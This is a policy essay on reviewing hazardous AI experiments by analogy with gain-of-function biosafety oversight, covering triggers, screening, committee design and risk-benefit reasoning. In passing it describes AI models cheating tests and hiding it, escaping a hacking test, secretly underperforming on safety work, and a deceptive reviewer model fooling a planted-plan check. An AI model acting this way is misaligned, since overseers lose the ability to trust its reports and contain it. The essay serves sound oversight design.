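- **Experiment:** Researchers submit any project of a listed type, such as training a model for weapons-related skill, removing its refusals or teaching it to deceive.
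- **Result:** Researchers submit any project that they intend to produce a model capable of serious harm, or that experts would expect to do so with non-trivial likelihood.

A student might fine-tune a half-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice to study misalignment. A company might train its leading model on laboratory procedures for dangerous viruses to measure the most harm it could do. The same company might train its next coding model in the usual way, by rewarding it for passing tests, and the model might learn to cheat and hide the cheating.

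| Trigger | Small misaligned model | Weapons-related fine-tune of a leading model | Ordinary training run that goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Not submitted | Submitted | Submitted, with every other run on a leading model |
| Experiment | Submitted | Submitted | Not submitted |
| Result | Not submitted | Submitted | Probably not submitted until someone notices the behavior |

All three triggers would require the weapons-related fine-tune to be submitted, so the choice between them depends mainly on the other two projects. The student's model could do very little harm, and a committee that had to approve every such model would soon have no time for anything else. The experiment trigger therefore needs to exclude models below some minimum level of ability.

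The coding model is harder to cover because only the model trigger reliably includes it, and that trigger also includes everything else the company does with its leading models. Computing power is an attractive measure because a developer can estimate it before training, without predicting how the model will behave. But fine-tuning uses very little computing, so the rule would also have to count what went into the original model. The limit would need regular revision too, since better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing. A limit based on test scores would need revising less often, though developers would have to agree on the tests.

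The result trigger can bring the coding model under review later if researchers have a duty to stop and report when they see something unexpected. The 2026 policy imposes such a duty on biologists. For AI, the duty would work only if somebody noticed the behavior, which is difficult if the model has learned to hide it.

The best rule would probably use an experiment's likely result as the main test and include a list of examples to make it easier to apply. Inglesby and colleagues suggested this for pathogens. Under their guidance, selecting flu viruses for spread between ferrets would normally need review, but adapting the MERS virus to mice to test drugs would normally not, as long as the researcher does not select for airborne spread. A list for AI could include weapons-related training of a leading model as an experiment that normally needs review, and training a tiny model on bad advice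 as one that normally does not. Researchers with unusual projects would still have to ask whether they need review.

### Screening a thousand projects

Under the 2026 policy, the lead researcher first attests in writing whether a project meets the trigger. Inglesby and colleagues favor having researchers and their institutions make the first assessment, since they have the earliest and clearest view of the work and can look for a safer way to do it, but want the government to check independently. The Institute for Progress would make institutions responsible instead of lead researchers, because laboratories often do not follow the method they proposed for identifying dangerous work.

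Whoever does the screening will make mistakes. Suppose that AI researchers plan 1,000 projects in a year and 20 of them are hazardous. Screening catches 80% of the hazardous projects and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These numbers are invented, but they show how the errors add up:

| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for review | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Cleared | 4 | 931 | 935 |
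| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The committee receives 65 projects, of which only 16, about a quarter, are hazardous. The screening correctly clears 95% of harmless projects, but harmless projects outnumber hazardous ones 49 to 1, so the remaining 5% still make up most of what the committee receives.

A broader trigger would miss fewer hazardous projects. If it caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 20% of the rest, one hazardous project would escape review, but the committee would have 215 projects to read instead of 65. The 150 extra reviews would catch three more hazardous projects. They might be worth doing if one of the three could cause a catastrophe and most of the extra reviews took an hour, but they would be much harder to defend if each took three months. EBRC (2023), a consortium of engineering biologists, warned that institutions with too much to review might shut down whole areas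 of research, or set the threshold for review so high that they missed chances to add safeguards.

An audit can find some of the projects that screening missed. The ITPRB may audit up to a quarter of cleared projects each year, which in the first example is about 234 of the 935. If it chose them at random and the auditors recognized every hazard they saw, the audit would find one of the four missed projects on average. There is roughly a 32% chance that it would find none (0.75⁴).

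Because the audit takes a lot of reading for each discovery, it may do more good as a deterrent. A researcher who lies could face up to a one-in-four chance of an audit and could lose federal funding. But the audit will not deter honest mistakes, and the policy does not require the ITPRB to audit anything.

AI companies could improve on a random sample by targeting their audits, because their computer systems usually record which model and data each training run uses. Suppose that 100 of the cleared projects involved leading models and included three of the four missed hazards. Auditing just those 100 would find all three, with less than half the work. A smaller random sample of the other projects would still be useful, since it could catch hazards that nobody expected.

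The Institute for Progress wants anonymized findings from spot audits published in a public repository, and Inglesby and colleagues want anonymized examples of past reviews to be shared. Both would help researchers and officials learn from earlier decisions.

### Whether the burden falls on the wrong researchers

Some safety researchers would object that a trigger for review mainly affects people who are open about the hazard. A researcher who wants to study deception has to write in her proposal that she will train a model to deceive. A product team that trains a model to write better software may also make it much better at hacking, but can describe the project as improving its coding. If the trigger is a list of hazardous-sounding experiments, review would delay the safety researcher but not the product team. Society would then learn less about the dangers of AI, and the work that creates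 most of them would not slow down.

The forum question *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* calls an ability a "capability" if people want AI systems to have it, and "gain of function" if no sane person would. On this definition, a product team would almost never do gain-of-function research, because its customers want what it is building. The author concedes that the two categories form a spectrum. One reply dismisses the distinction, arguing that all technological development adds functions to matter and that what counts is how dangerous the new function is.

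Biosecurity advisers came to a similar view. NSABB (2023) said that reviewers should look at what pathogen an activity could produce, not at the method, and that vaccine and surveillance research should no longer be automatically exempt from review. Inglesby and colleagues agreed, and said that a good purpose counts as a benefit when reviewers weigh the project but does not excuse the researcher from submitting it.

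They also feared that exempting research done for good purposes would encourage researchers to exaggerate its benefits. Scientists who recreated the 1918 flu virus, for example, claimed many benefits for public health. According to Inglesby and colleagues, all of these benefits came from the virus's genetic sequence or from existing biological knowledge, so nobody had needed to make the live virus.

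A review requirement for AI research can likewise apply regardless of a project's purpose. If it covers any project likely to push a model's hacking skill past a set score, the product team has to submit its coding model, but the safety researcher does not have to submit her small deceptive model. When she does need approval, the committee could review standard experiments faster by relying on earlier decisions, as Inglesby and colleagues suggest for well-understood steps in vaccine production.

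This answers the objection well, but it would make review much more ambitious. Companies expect nearly every new leading model to be better at hacking than the last, so the committee would review most of their major training runs. The workload would be manageable because there are few such runs. But the companies would resist much harder, because the committee could delay their main products as well as their side experiments.

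Even a neutrally worded rule would favor product teams that don't test their models for dangerous abilities. A safety researcher who measures a model's hacking skill produces evidence that her project needs review, while a product team that never measures it can honestly attest that it expects nothing dangerous. To treat them equally, the rule would have to require the same tests from everyone who trains a model above a certain level of ability.

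## Who would sit on the committee

The decision on a proposed experiment depends on who reviews the plan. A virologist notices different problems from a computer security specialist, and a close colleague of the applicants may accept something that a stranger would question. Biologists have written membership rules for several review bodies, and those rules differ a good deal.

### The seats on the biological bodies

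Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) and institutional review entities (IREs) are local, while the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) and the independent third-party review body (ITPRB) are federal.

| Body | Size and expertise | Seats for the public | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBC | At least five members who can jointly assess the safety of genetic engineering | At least two people from outside the institution | Members cannot review projects they work on or have a direct financial interest in |
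| IRE | At least five members, all with relevant life-science expertise | Encouraged but not required | Members must have no conflict with the research under review |
| NSABB | Up to 25 voting experts, plus non-voting officials from at least eight federal bodies | "Public perspective" is one optional field among many | Recused members do not count toward the quorum |
| ITPRB | Officials and experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement and ethics, with no set number | None required | The body must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts |

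The scientists on an IBC judge whether the planned containment suits the organism. NIH's current guidelines (2024) also require institutions that do high-containment work to include their biosafety officer, who knows the buildings and the staff. Some plant and animal experiments require a specialist in plant or animal containment. The two outsiders represent nearby residents' interests in health and the environment. They can be experts too, since NIH suggests local health officials or people active in occupational health. NIH also recommends including a member of the laboratory's technical staff, presumably because technicians handle the material every day.

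Insiders can still hold a large majority. At the Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, the ten voting members are seven of the center's scientists, its biosafety officer and two outsiders.

An IRE has the narrower job of assessing possible gain-of-function research, so the U.S. government wants all five members to be subject experts. It also suggests nondisclosure agreements to protect sensitive details. IRE members also help prepare the case that the ITPRB will judge.

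The NSABB's voting experts serve as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. Federal officials also sit on the board and can tell it what their agencies know, but they cannot vote. NIH's page for the board lists eleven of these officials and only five voting members. An NIH employee must approve every meeting and agenda, so the board cannot take up a question on its own.

The ITPRB members' expertise covers most of the ways an experiment could go wrong. A microbiologist can predict what the altered organism will do, and a specialist in medical countermeasures knows whether any drug or vaccine would stop it. The law-enforcement and national-security members can consider who might want to misuse it, while the cybersecurity member looks at how well the laboratory protects its data. An ethicist can ask whether the people exposed to the risk are the ones who would benefit.

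### Two designs for AI

Jordan, then a public administration scholar at Virginia Tech, combined features of three older kinds of committee in her 2019 design. Like the boards that protect human subjects, her AI committees would work from a short statement of principles, and the public could look up projects in a register. Like animal-care committees, they would have to include experts in what they review, whom she calls "robot veterinarians". She took risk groups from IBCs, along with a route for sending the most worrying projects to a federal committee.

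Each local committee would have at least seven human members. Together they would have expertise in designing and programming AI, and at least one would be a community member with no tie to the institution. As AI became more capable, one member would also represent the interests of AI systems, much as veterinarians and animal-welfare advocates do for animals. Because that member's role would be to protect AI systems rather than the public, a committee created to prevent dangerous experiments could reasonably omit the position.

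The design has gaps that matter for hazardous experiments. It does not require a computer security specialist or anyone from the field where the harm would occur. The risk groups depend mainly on how far a system interferes with people's decisions and welfare. Autocorrect is in group 2 because it may weaken people's grammar, and a superintelligence that copies itself is in group 4. It is unclear which group would include a model trained to break into computer networks. Jordan would prefer to send research with weapons potential to the federal committee, which would then need the missing specialists. She also warns that some older review systems concentrated their experts in the body that governed the boards and left too few on the boards.

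Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, start from AI companies and set out the choices a company would face. They think no single design suits everyone, but on several points they have a clear preference:

- **Appointment:** A special formation committee should usually pick the first members, and the board should pick their successors. Google appointed its own eight-member council in 2019, and closed it a week after the announcement because of protests against two of the members. Removing a member should take a special majority and a special reason, and should never be a punishment for how she decided a case.
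- **Powers:** A board could give advice, oversee the release of models, commission outside tests or even veto a decision. Advice is easy to ignore. Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned.
- **Legal form:** A board of employees finds information more easily, but management can disband it. An external board can sign a contract that makes its decisions binding. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram content, has this power. Meta pays several years' money in advance into a trust, which funds the separate company that employs the board's members as contractors.

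Schuett and colleagues also warn that a board may fail to act if it needs too large a majority or too many members present. If a board has to vote to raise an objection, inaction favors the company, which can carry on in the meantime. Under prior review, however, the experiment does not start if the committee cannot assemble enough members, and a company would have good reason to complain.

### A panel of seven

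Suppose a panel of seven people had to review an AI company's plan to train its leading model on laboratory procedures for dangerous viruses.

Two members would be machine-learning researchers. They would estimate how much the training is likely to improve the model and ask whether a weaker model could answer the same question. At least one should have done this kind of fine-tuning before, because the choice of training data can change the result considerably. Having two lets them check each other's forecasts, which the rest of the committee could not easily do.

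A computer security specialist would ask who can copy the weights, how the company would notice a theft, and whether the test machines are really cut off from the internet. The specialist should also treat the model itself as a possible intruder, because OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test in July 2026.

The fourth member would be an expert in the field where the research could cause harm, in this case a virologist. She could tell whether the training material contains information that any graduate student can look up or practical knowledge that specialists learn from each other. For a hacking experiment, the seat would go to someone who tests the defenses of real networks. For a model trained to deceive, it could go to a researcher who works on detecting deception. IBCs already bring in plant or animal experts for particular projects in a similar way.

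Two outsiders would represent the public, as on an IBC, because one person alone among specialists might find it hard to keep objecting. The rules for NIH's own animal-care committees define an outsider in a useful way (NIH, 2025). Neither the member nor their immediate family can be current or former users of laboratory animals or have any affiliation with the institution. An AI panel could similarly exclude current and former employees of AI companies, and probably shareholders too. The outsiders need not live near the laboratory, because a thief could use stolen weights anywhere, whereas a leaking virus would endanger the neighbors first.

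The last member is the chair, who assigns reviewers and decides when the panel has enough information to vote. The chair should not report to the head of research, who wants the experiment to go ahead. The rules of the University of Alabama's *institutional biosafety committee* forbid faculty, staff and administrators to pressure its members or override their decisions. That is a good rule, but the committee still works under the university's vice president for research. A company could appoint the chair for a fixed term and have her report to its board of directors or, better still, to an outside body.

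The company's own safety staff could attend without a vote, like the federal officials on the NSABB.

### Too few independent experts

AI would need far fewer reviewers than biology. Jordan counted 1,362 registered institutional biosafety committees in 2019. At the minimum of five members each, two of them outsiders, these committees needed 6,810 members, including 2,724 outsiders. Ten AI companies with a seven-member panel each would need 70 people.

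But it may be hard to find even the 20 machine-learning researchers among those 70. Most people who know how the leading models respond to fine-tuning learned it at the companies that train them. Many of the others work for groups that need those companies' permission to study unreleased models, and a reviewer from such a group may worry about losing that access after refusing an important experiment.

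Pay and time also make recruitment harder. Schuett and colleagues expect few qualified people to be willing to serve full time, since they already have jobs or better offers. Axon paid its ethics board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and the board held two official meetings a year. That pay and schedule would not be enough for a panel that has to understand complicated training plans and answer within weeks. Members of Meta's Oversight Board work part time, reportedly for six-figure pay, and the board has a budget of $20 million a year.

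One solution is for several companies to share a panel. Schuett and colleagues point out that an external board with several clients would build more expertise and spread its costs. The panel would also depend less on any one company, though it might still hesitate to offend them as a group.

Excluding everyone with industry ties would be a mistake, because the panel might then not understand the plans. NIH lets an IBC member with a conflict of interest answer the committee's questions but take no other part in the review. An AI panel could question the company's researchers in the same way and reserve votes for academics, government testers, and people who have left the industry and sold their shares. Employees of rival companies would be poor voting members, because they would learn a competitor's secrets and their employer might benefit from a delay.

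### What outsiders can see

A company may object that outsiders cannot review an experiment without learning its trade secrets or a dangerous method. Biology has dealt with this by restricting membership. In 2012, the year the board voted on the bird-flu papers, its charter required every member to hold a security clearance of Secret or higher (NSABB (2012)). The 2024 charter has no such requirement. Requiring clearances for AI would worsen the shortage of experts, since the US generally grants them only to citizens and many AI researchers come from abroad.

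Nondisclosure agreements exclude fewer people, and AI companies already use them. Outside groups have also begun to review confidential material about the companies' models. In 2026, METR and SecureBio reviewed risk reports by Anthropic. SecureBio examined the chemical and biological section of the February report and called this the first external review of its kind. According to the reading list in Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, SecureBio worked from an unredacted report, so it could check claims that the public could not.

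This is good evidence that a company can show outsiders sensitive material about biological weapons, but weaker evidence that outsiders could review experiments in advance. A risk report is the company's own account of its models and safeguards, and the company has already decided which tests to run and how to describe them. A reviewer can look for gaps in the argument but may have no way to learn of a test that the report omits. METR had a similar problem with gpt-oss in 2025, when OpenAI told it that thresholds existed but did not disclose them.

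Schuett and colleagues expect this difficulty with any external board. A company can withhold information, send it late, or bury the important part in a long document, perhaps without meaning to. They advise boards to compare several sources and get to know a few trusted employees. An AI panel should also be able to read the records of earlier training runs and to talk, without a manager present, to the people who will run the experiment.

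Secrecy limits the public's representatives most. An outsider who has signed a nondisclosure agreement can object during a meeting but cannot tell anyone outside it what she objected to. The ITPRB will have to publish a yearly report on its recommendations, omitting sensitive information. An AI panel could do the same and include the vote on each project, so the public could at least see whether the outsiders were regularly outvoted.

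### Approving colleagues' work

Current IBC rules bar scientists from reviewing their own projects but allow them to review those of a close colleague, who may review theirs a month later. NIH's 2026 draft would extend the ban to any other conflict of interest, which could cover close colleagues if institutions interpret it strictly.

Financial conflicts are harder to avoid in an AI company than in a university. Employees often own shares, and a successful model can make all of them richer. A strict definition of financial interest would cover the whole staff for every important experiment, while a loose one would cover only the project's team. This is a strong reason to give most of the votes to people from outside the company.

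Excluding members with conflicts can leave very few people to decide. NIH's draft still counts these members toward the quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote. Suppose a committee of five needs three people present, and two of the three who attend work on the project. The meeting is valid, and the third member decides alone. Under the NSABB's stricter charter, if two of five members had to step aside, the quorum would be a majority of the other three, so at least two of them would have to attend. An AI panel should follow the NSABB's rule, particularly if it is small.

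### Local, national or both

A panel inside each company would know the machines and the people, and could answer quickly. A national panel would be more independent and could bring together the few available experts. But it could review only the projects sent to it, and under P3CO there were three in five years. It could also be late, as the ITPRB's slow start suggests.

Two levels of review can combine these advantages if each has a clear job. NIH's draft divides the work sensibly for the most dangerous organisms, those in Risk Groups 3 and 4. NIH reviews the first request to study one of them at a lower containment level. Once it has approved the lower level for an organism, local committees can approve later requests themselves. NIH also reviews new organisms that have no risk group. The national experts therefore spend their time on new questions, while local committees apply NIH's earlier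 decisions.

In an AI version, the national panel could review the first attempt to train a leading model on virology, and the company's panel could review repeats under the same safeguards. The national panel's precedents would have to expire sooner than in biology, because a more capable model may learn much more from the same training. A company that moved to a clearly stronger model would need to return to the national panel.

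The national panel also needs a way to find projects that nobody refers to it. Jordan modeled her federal committee on NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. Until 2019, its 15 members held public hearings on projects that either a local committee or NIH thought needed more scrutiny. Because NIH could call for a hearing itself, a local committee could not keep a project from national review by approving it. For AI, each company's panel could send the national panel a list of every project it approved. Jordan thinks Congress would have to authorize a federal committee like this.

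Universities and small companies may run too few hazardous experiments to justify their own panel. They could hire an outside one, as many institutions do for biosafety. According to NIH's *FAQs on Externally Administered IBCs*, an outside biosafety committee must have expertise suited to the institution's research and include at least two people who represent the community around the institution.

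Two levels of review seem best for companies with leading models. A company panel would handle routine work and prepare difficult cases, while a national panel would rule on the few experiments that could produce a model capable of serious harm.

### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems could do some of the reviewing. Jordan suggested in 2019 that AI might one day review AI research, and in September 2026 RAND proposed defined criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research that both human experts and AI systems could apply. RAND's proposal concerns biology, but AI companies also need to review many plans consistently. Human auditors may have time to check only a sample of the projects that researchers declare harmless. An AI system could read them all, compare each with earlier decisions and flag any that look wrong. It would also have no financial stake in the company and no need to please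 colleagues.

However, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. A reviewing model that did this could produce a report that looked complete but left out the most serious hazard, and the panel would have no reason to doubt it. This risk is especially concerning if the reviewer is a version of the model that the experiment would alter.

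A panel could test an AI reviewer by adding invented plans that contain known hazards to the real ones and counting how many hazards it catches. This test would find a careless reviewer more reliably than a deceptive one, since a model that recognized the invented plans might review only those carefully. The panel could also use models from two developers, provided that both ran on isolated machines to keep the plans secret.

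For now, the safest rule would be to let AI reviewers add projects to the panel's list but never remove any. If the AI missed a hazard, the human screeners would still be as likely to catch it as before, provided they kept screening as carefully. But people tend to relax when they think someone else is checking. Schuett and colleagues raise the same concern about ethics boards, which might lead a company's other teams to assess risks less thoroughly.

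## How the committee would weigh risk against benefit

A panel with the right members still needs a standard for approving or refusing an experiment. US reviewers of pandemic-pathogen research had one under P3CO, but they still had to judge how much risk a given benefit could justify. The dispute over bird flu shows how widely experts' estimates of that risk can differ.

### Eight criteria for pandemic pathogens

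Under HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), a project had to meet eight criteria, and reviewers had to recommend against funding it if it failed even one. Seven of the criteria answer five questions:

| Question | P3CO criteria |
|---|---|
| How likely is harm? | The researchers will communicate the results responsibly, and the type of funding allows oversight throughout the project |
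| How large could the harm be? | The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic |
| What is the benefit? | Independent experts find the science sound, and the potential benefits to society justify the potential risks |
| Is there a safer way to the same answer? | No feasible alternative would work equally well with less risk |
| Is the team competent? | The researcher and the institution have shown that they can work safely and securely and respond quickly to accidents |

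The eighth is that the research must be ethically justifiable, with justice and scientific freedom among the values to consider.

The pandemic criterion probably concerns benefit as well as risk, which would explain why a project could apparently fail it by being too safe. *A simple benefit assessment framework to support decisions on human pathogen research* (2024) rates the benefits as smaller when the pathogen is unlikely to evolve naturally, since studying a virus that would never arise in nature reveals little about the next pandemic. A model organism has the same weakness if its failure would never arise in ordinary training.

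None of the criteria includes a number. Reviewers could ask for changes instead of refusing a project. HHS reviewed two projects that the 2014 funding pause had interrupted, found them acceptable, and recommended changes to increase the potential benefits and reduce the risks.

The U.S. government's 2026 policy leaves the ITPRB to write its own criteria but defines the harm that matters as "significant negative societal consequences." These could include an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system stops working properly, heavy trade losses for an important farm product, or an information hazard. Benefit has a smaller role than it had under P3CO, because the government will not fund dangerous gain-of-function research however useful it is. But reviewers can weigh the value of new drugs and vaccines when they judge the consequences. Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo (2025), in *Ethical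 criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research*, draw on their experience of the earlier federal reviews and suggest judging these consequences in several layers.

The defined criteria that RAND recommends would go further. An earlier RAND framework for deciding whether to publish hazardous biological findings, *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), shows how scoring can work. Reviewers rate probability and impact on five-point scales, and the two ratings place the research in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. Low-risk work proceeds freely, high-risk work may continue with limits on publishing its methods or data, and in rare cases an extremely risky project stops.

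Scales make reviewers' judgments easier to compare, but reviewers can still disagree. For *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026), three biodefense professionals, each with more than 15 years of experience, assessed 22 papers on viruses. According to *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), a summary of that work, they agreed that nine papers described dangerous gain-of-function research and that six did not, but split on the other seven. They were assessing finished papers that included results, whereas a committee has to judge a plan.

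### Two estimates of the same risk

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), two critics of the bird-flu experiments, tried to replace general arguments with a calculation. They estimated the chance that one laboratory would start a pandemic during one year of work on a virulent flu virus that spreads easily.

1. US laboratories working with dangerous microbes had reported four infections at BSL-3 over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year.
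2. Models of flu put the chance that an infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.
3. Past flu pandemics had infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. The new virus might kill anywhere from 1% of the people it infected to 60%, the approximate death rate among known human cases of H5N1. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the resulting deaths at between 2 million and 1.4 billion.
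4. Combining the chance with the deaths gives an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million people for each year that one laboratory does this work.

The figure of 2 million seems to be a slip. If 24% of seven billion people caught the virus and 1% of them died, about 17 million would die. That figure also fits the expected toll of 2,000 much better.

Lipsitch and Inglesby offered the calculation as an illustration and listed reasons why it might be too high or too low. Flu laboratories often have better protection than an ordinary BSL-3 laboratory, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, so the true infection rate at BSL-3 was probably higher. A second set of records, from one NIH institute's own laboratories, gave a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of infection per full-time worker per year.

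Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the experiments, replied in January 2015. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same infection reports but adjusted them for conditions in his own laboratory:

| What Fouchier took into account | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| None of the reported infections involved a virus | Infection rate below 1 in 70,000 per worker per year |
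| Sealed cabinets, experienced staff and work in pairs | Infections divided by 10 |
| Vaccinated staff | Infections cut by 65% |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | Infections cut by 80% |
| Less virus shed by a vaccinated and treated worker | Chance of spread divided by 100 |
| Quarantine after any exposure | Chance of spread divided by 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets instead of people | Chance of spread divided by 2 |

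Fouchier concluded that one of the ten people with access to the laboratory would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years. Even the lowest estimate of the risk from Lipsitch and Inglesby is more than three million times higher.

Much of the gap comes from three round numbers in Fouchier's calculation. He acknowledged that nobody knew how much safer the cabinets and training made his laboratory, and assumed a factor of at least 10. The two factors of 100 were also partly assumed. Without these three factors, his estimate would fall from 33 billion years to 330,000.

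In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby objected to nearly every step of Fouchier's calculation. They called the factor of 10 arbitrary, and thought vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious at best, not 100 times. Many workers in the original records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so Fouchier was counting some of the protection twice. He had also left bacterial infections out of his count but kept bacterial laboratories in the total he divided by. Finally, he had set the upper limit on the rate of an event nobody had seen at one divided by the number of years observed, when the usual limit is three divided by that number.

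Their most useful objection for AI concerns human error. In three recent incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, dangerous material had left a secure laboratory because staff wrongly thought it was safe. Sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff do not protect someone in another building who opens the wrong tube. Quarantine works only if somebody notices the exposure, and *Assessing and managing the risks of potential pandemic pathogen research* (Rozell, 2015) cites an estimate that 5% to 15% of laboratory escapes would go undetected.

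An AI company could easily make a similar calculation. If isolated machines, access controls and monitoring software each fail one time in 100, all three will fail together one time in a million, but only if the failures are independent. They are not independent if a single mistake can defeat all three, as when an employee copies the wrong model to an ordinary server.

Lipsitch and Inglesby made the stronger argument about method, although their own estimate is imprecise, with the top of their range for expected deaths 700 times the bottom. They also noticed that Fouchier's defense of the experiment's safety weakened the case for its benefits. If a ferret-adapted virus spreads poorly in people, its mutations are a poor guide to which wild viruses threaten people. An AI team that calls its model organism too artificial to be dangerous should expect a committee to ask what researchers can learn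 from it about real models.

### What the Gryphon study could measure

In a much larger attempt, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific produced a 1,001-page assessment of accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits under a $1.1 million NIH contract, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*.

Gryphon could estimate how much an experiment changed the risk compared with work on the unmodified virus. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) gave the example of altering a recent seasonal flu strain so that people's existing immunity no longer recognizes it. The altered strain would be two to three times as likely to escape local control and might cause ten times as many deaths worldwide, so the risk would be 20 to 30 times as high.

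NIH had also asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but Gryphon could not supply a reliable figure. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) attribute this to a lack of data on human error, which they considered the main cause of laboratory accidents. They found only one set of error measurements from biological laboratories, a study of animal bites, and had to borrow most error rates from aerospace and nuclear power. The United States also had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents and near misses. Comparing two viruses avoids much of this problem because the unknown error rate affects both and largely cancels out.

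Other people still wanted an absolute number. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* interprets Gryphon's report as suggesting a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in US research would start a pandemic. This range covers the whole country, while Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the risk from a single laboratory, so it implies a lower risk than theirs. But there is too little data on human error behind the range to show which estimate is closer to the truth.

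Gryphon's conclusions about benefits were even less quantitative. It identified types of flu and coronavirus research with critical benefits, but did not give those benefits a value that could be compared with the expected deaths. The government also had no agreed level of acceptable risk. Casagrande told a National Academy of Sciences meeting that a 100-fold increase in risk might not be a reason to refuse funding if the original risk was tiny. Reviewers could use his figures to help decide whether an experiment needed more safeguards, but not to determine whether it was worth doing.

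The choice of benchmark also affected the results. Gryphon first used the 1918 pandemic strain. After accounting for the fact that people who had caught the 2009 pandemic flu had some protection against the 1918 strain, it found that the 1957 pandemic strain was the riskiest. Making a virus more transmissible hardly increased the risk relative to the 1957 strain. An AI committee should therefore choose its benchmark before it sees the proposals, or applicants will choose one that makes their experiment look safe.

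### The same questions for an AI experiment

A hazardous AI experiment can harm outsiders in four main ways. The model may escape from the machines it runs on. Somebody may steal its weights, or the researchers may release them. Others may learn the method and repeat it on a stronger model. The test itself may also hurt people, for example if a model meant to attack a practice network reaches a hospital's real one.

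These risks depend on different features of the experiment, so a single "danger" score would hide important differences between them. The risk of theft depends on how capable the model is, and thieves may not care whether it is misaligned. The risk of escape depends more on what the model tends to do and how well the company has isolated it. The risk of harm during a test depends largely on whether the model has any connection to live systems or real people. Secure storage does little to stop the method from spreading, because a short description may be enough for another team to repeat the work. Once other people have read that description, the company cannot withdraw it, even by deleting the model.

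The clearest benefit is finding a flaw before deployment. For instance, OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss informed its decision to publish the weights. A committee can ask any applicant which decision depends on the experiment and what result would change it. If the company would release the model whatever the test showed, this benefit is close to zero.

The second benefit is that researchers can test monitoring software on a known case, such as a model they have trained to deceive. If the software misses the deception, they learn not to rely on it. They learn less if it catches the deception, because a failure that arises naturally may look different.

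The hardest benefit to judge is an experiment's value as evidence for policy. Supporters of the H5N1 experiments valued the proof that a few mutations could let the virus spread through the air. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that some governments had already been stockpiling vaccines before the experiments, and that they saw no effect of the experiments on preparations for an H5N1 pandemic. A team that promises to persuade governments should at least name the decision it hopes to influence and explain why existing evidence has not been enough.

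Lipsitch and Inglesby also argued that reviewers should compare an experiment with other uses of the same money and time. Any research may bring unexpected benefits, so that possibility is no reason to prefer hazardous research. For AI, the alternative to building a deceptive model might be a year of work on better monitoring, or a close study of failures in models that people already use.

### What the experiment adds

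Marginal risk is the risk that an experiment adds beyond what people could do without it. If anyone can download a model that is just as good at hacking, a thief gains little by stealing the one in the experiment. Gryphon applied this reasoning to publications and found that further flu studies of this kind carried little information risk, because the dangerous methods were already in print, while coronavirus studies still carried significant information risk.

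If criminals already have similar tools, a new model adds less risk of misuse, but the harm from an accident is not reduced. A company whose network is broken into by an experimental model suffers the same damage whether or not other models could have done it. A committee should therefore discount the harm that existing tools already make possible when it considers theft, release and the spread of the method, but count the harm from an escape or a careless test in full.

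Small additions also accumulate. If ten successive experiments each raise the existing risk by 10%, the total risk grows to 2.6 times its original level, though every applicant could truthfully call the increase small. The committee can guard against this by measuring every project in a given year against the same starting point. It should be especially doubtful of a company that justifies its next experiment by pointing to a model the company itself released.

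### Safer substitutes

The requirement to look for a safer method is older than P3CO. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, take it from the Nuremberg Code, an early statement of research ethics. The code allows scientists to risk human life only if the humanitarian benefits sufficiently offset the risks and no safer method could achieve those benefits.

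AI researchers have several substitutes that virologists lack, the simplest of which is a smaller model. Emergent misalignment appears even in a model that runs on a laptop, so researchers can study how it arises without using a leading model. They will learn less about how a leading model would behave, since a small model may be unable to carry out a complicated deception.

Researchers can also replace the dangerous task with a harmless stand-in. To test a lie detector, they might train a model to hide a preference for a particular color instead of an intention to sabotage code. To measure how much fine-tuning improves a model's laboratory skills, they could use difficult procedures unrelated to weapons. The stand-in is less convincing if the dangerous task requires knowledge that the harmless one doesn't, and a committee would want some evidence that the results carry over.

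The third substitute is to do the experiment but not release the model's weights. This makes the work harder for other groups to check, though the researchers could let them send questions to the model without giving them a copy. It is hard to think of a scientific benefit that would justify openly releasing the weights of a leading model trained on weapons-related material.

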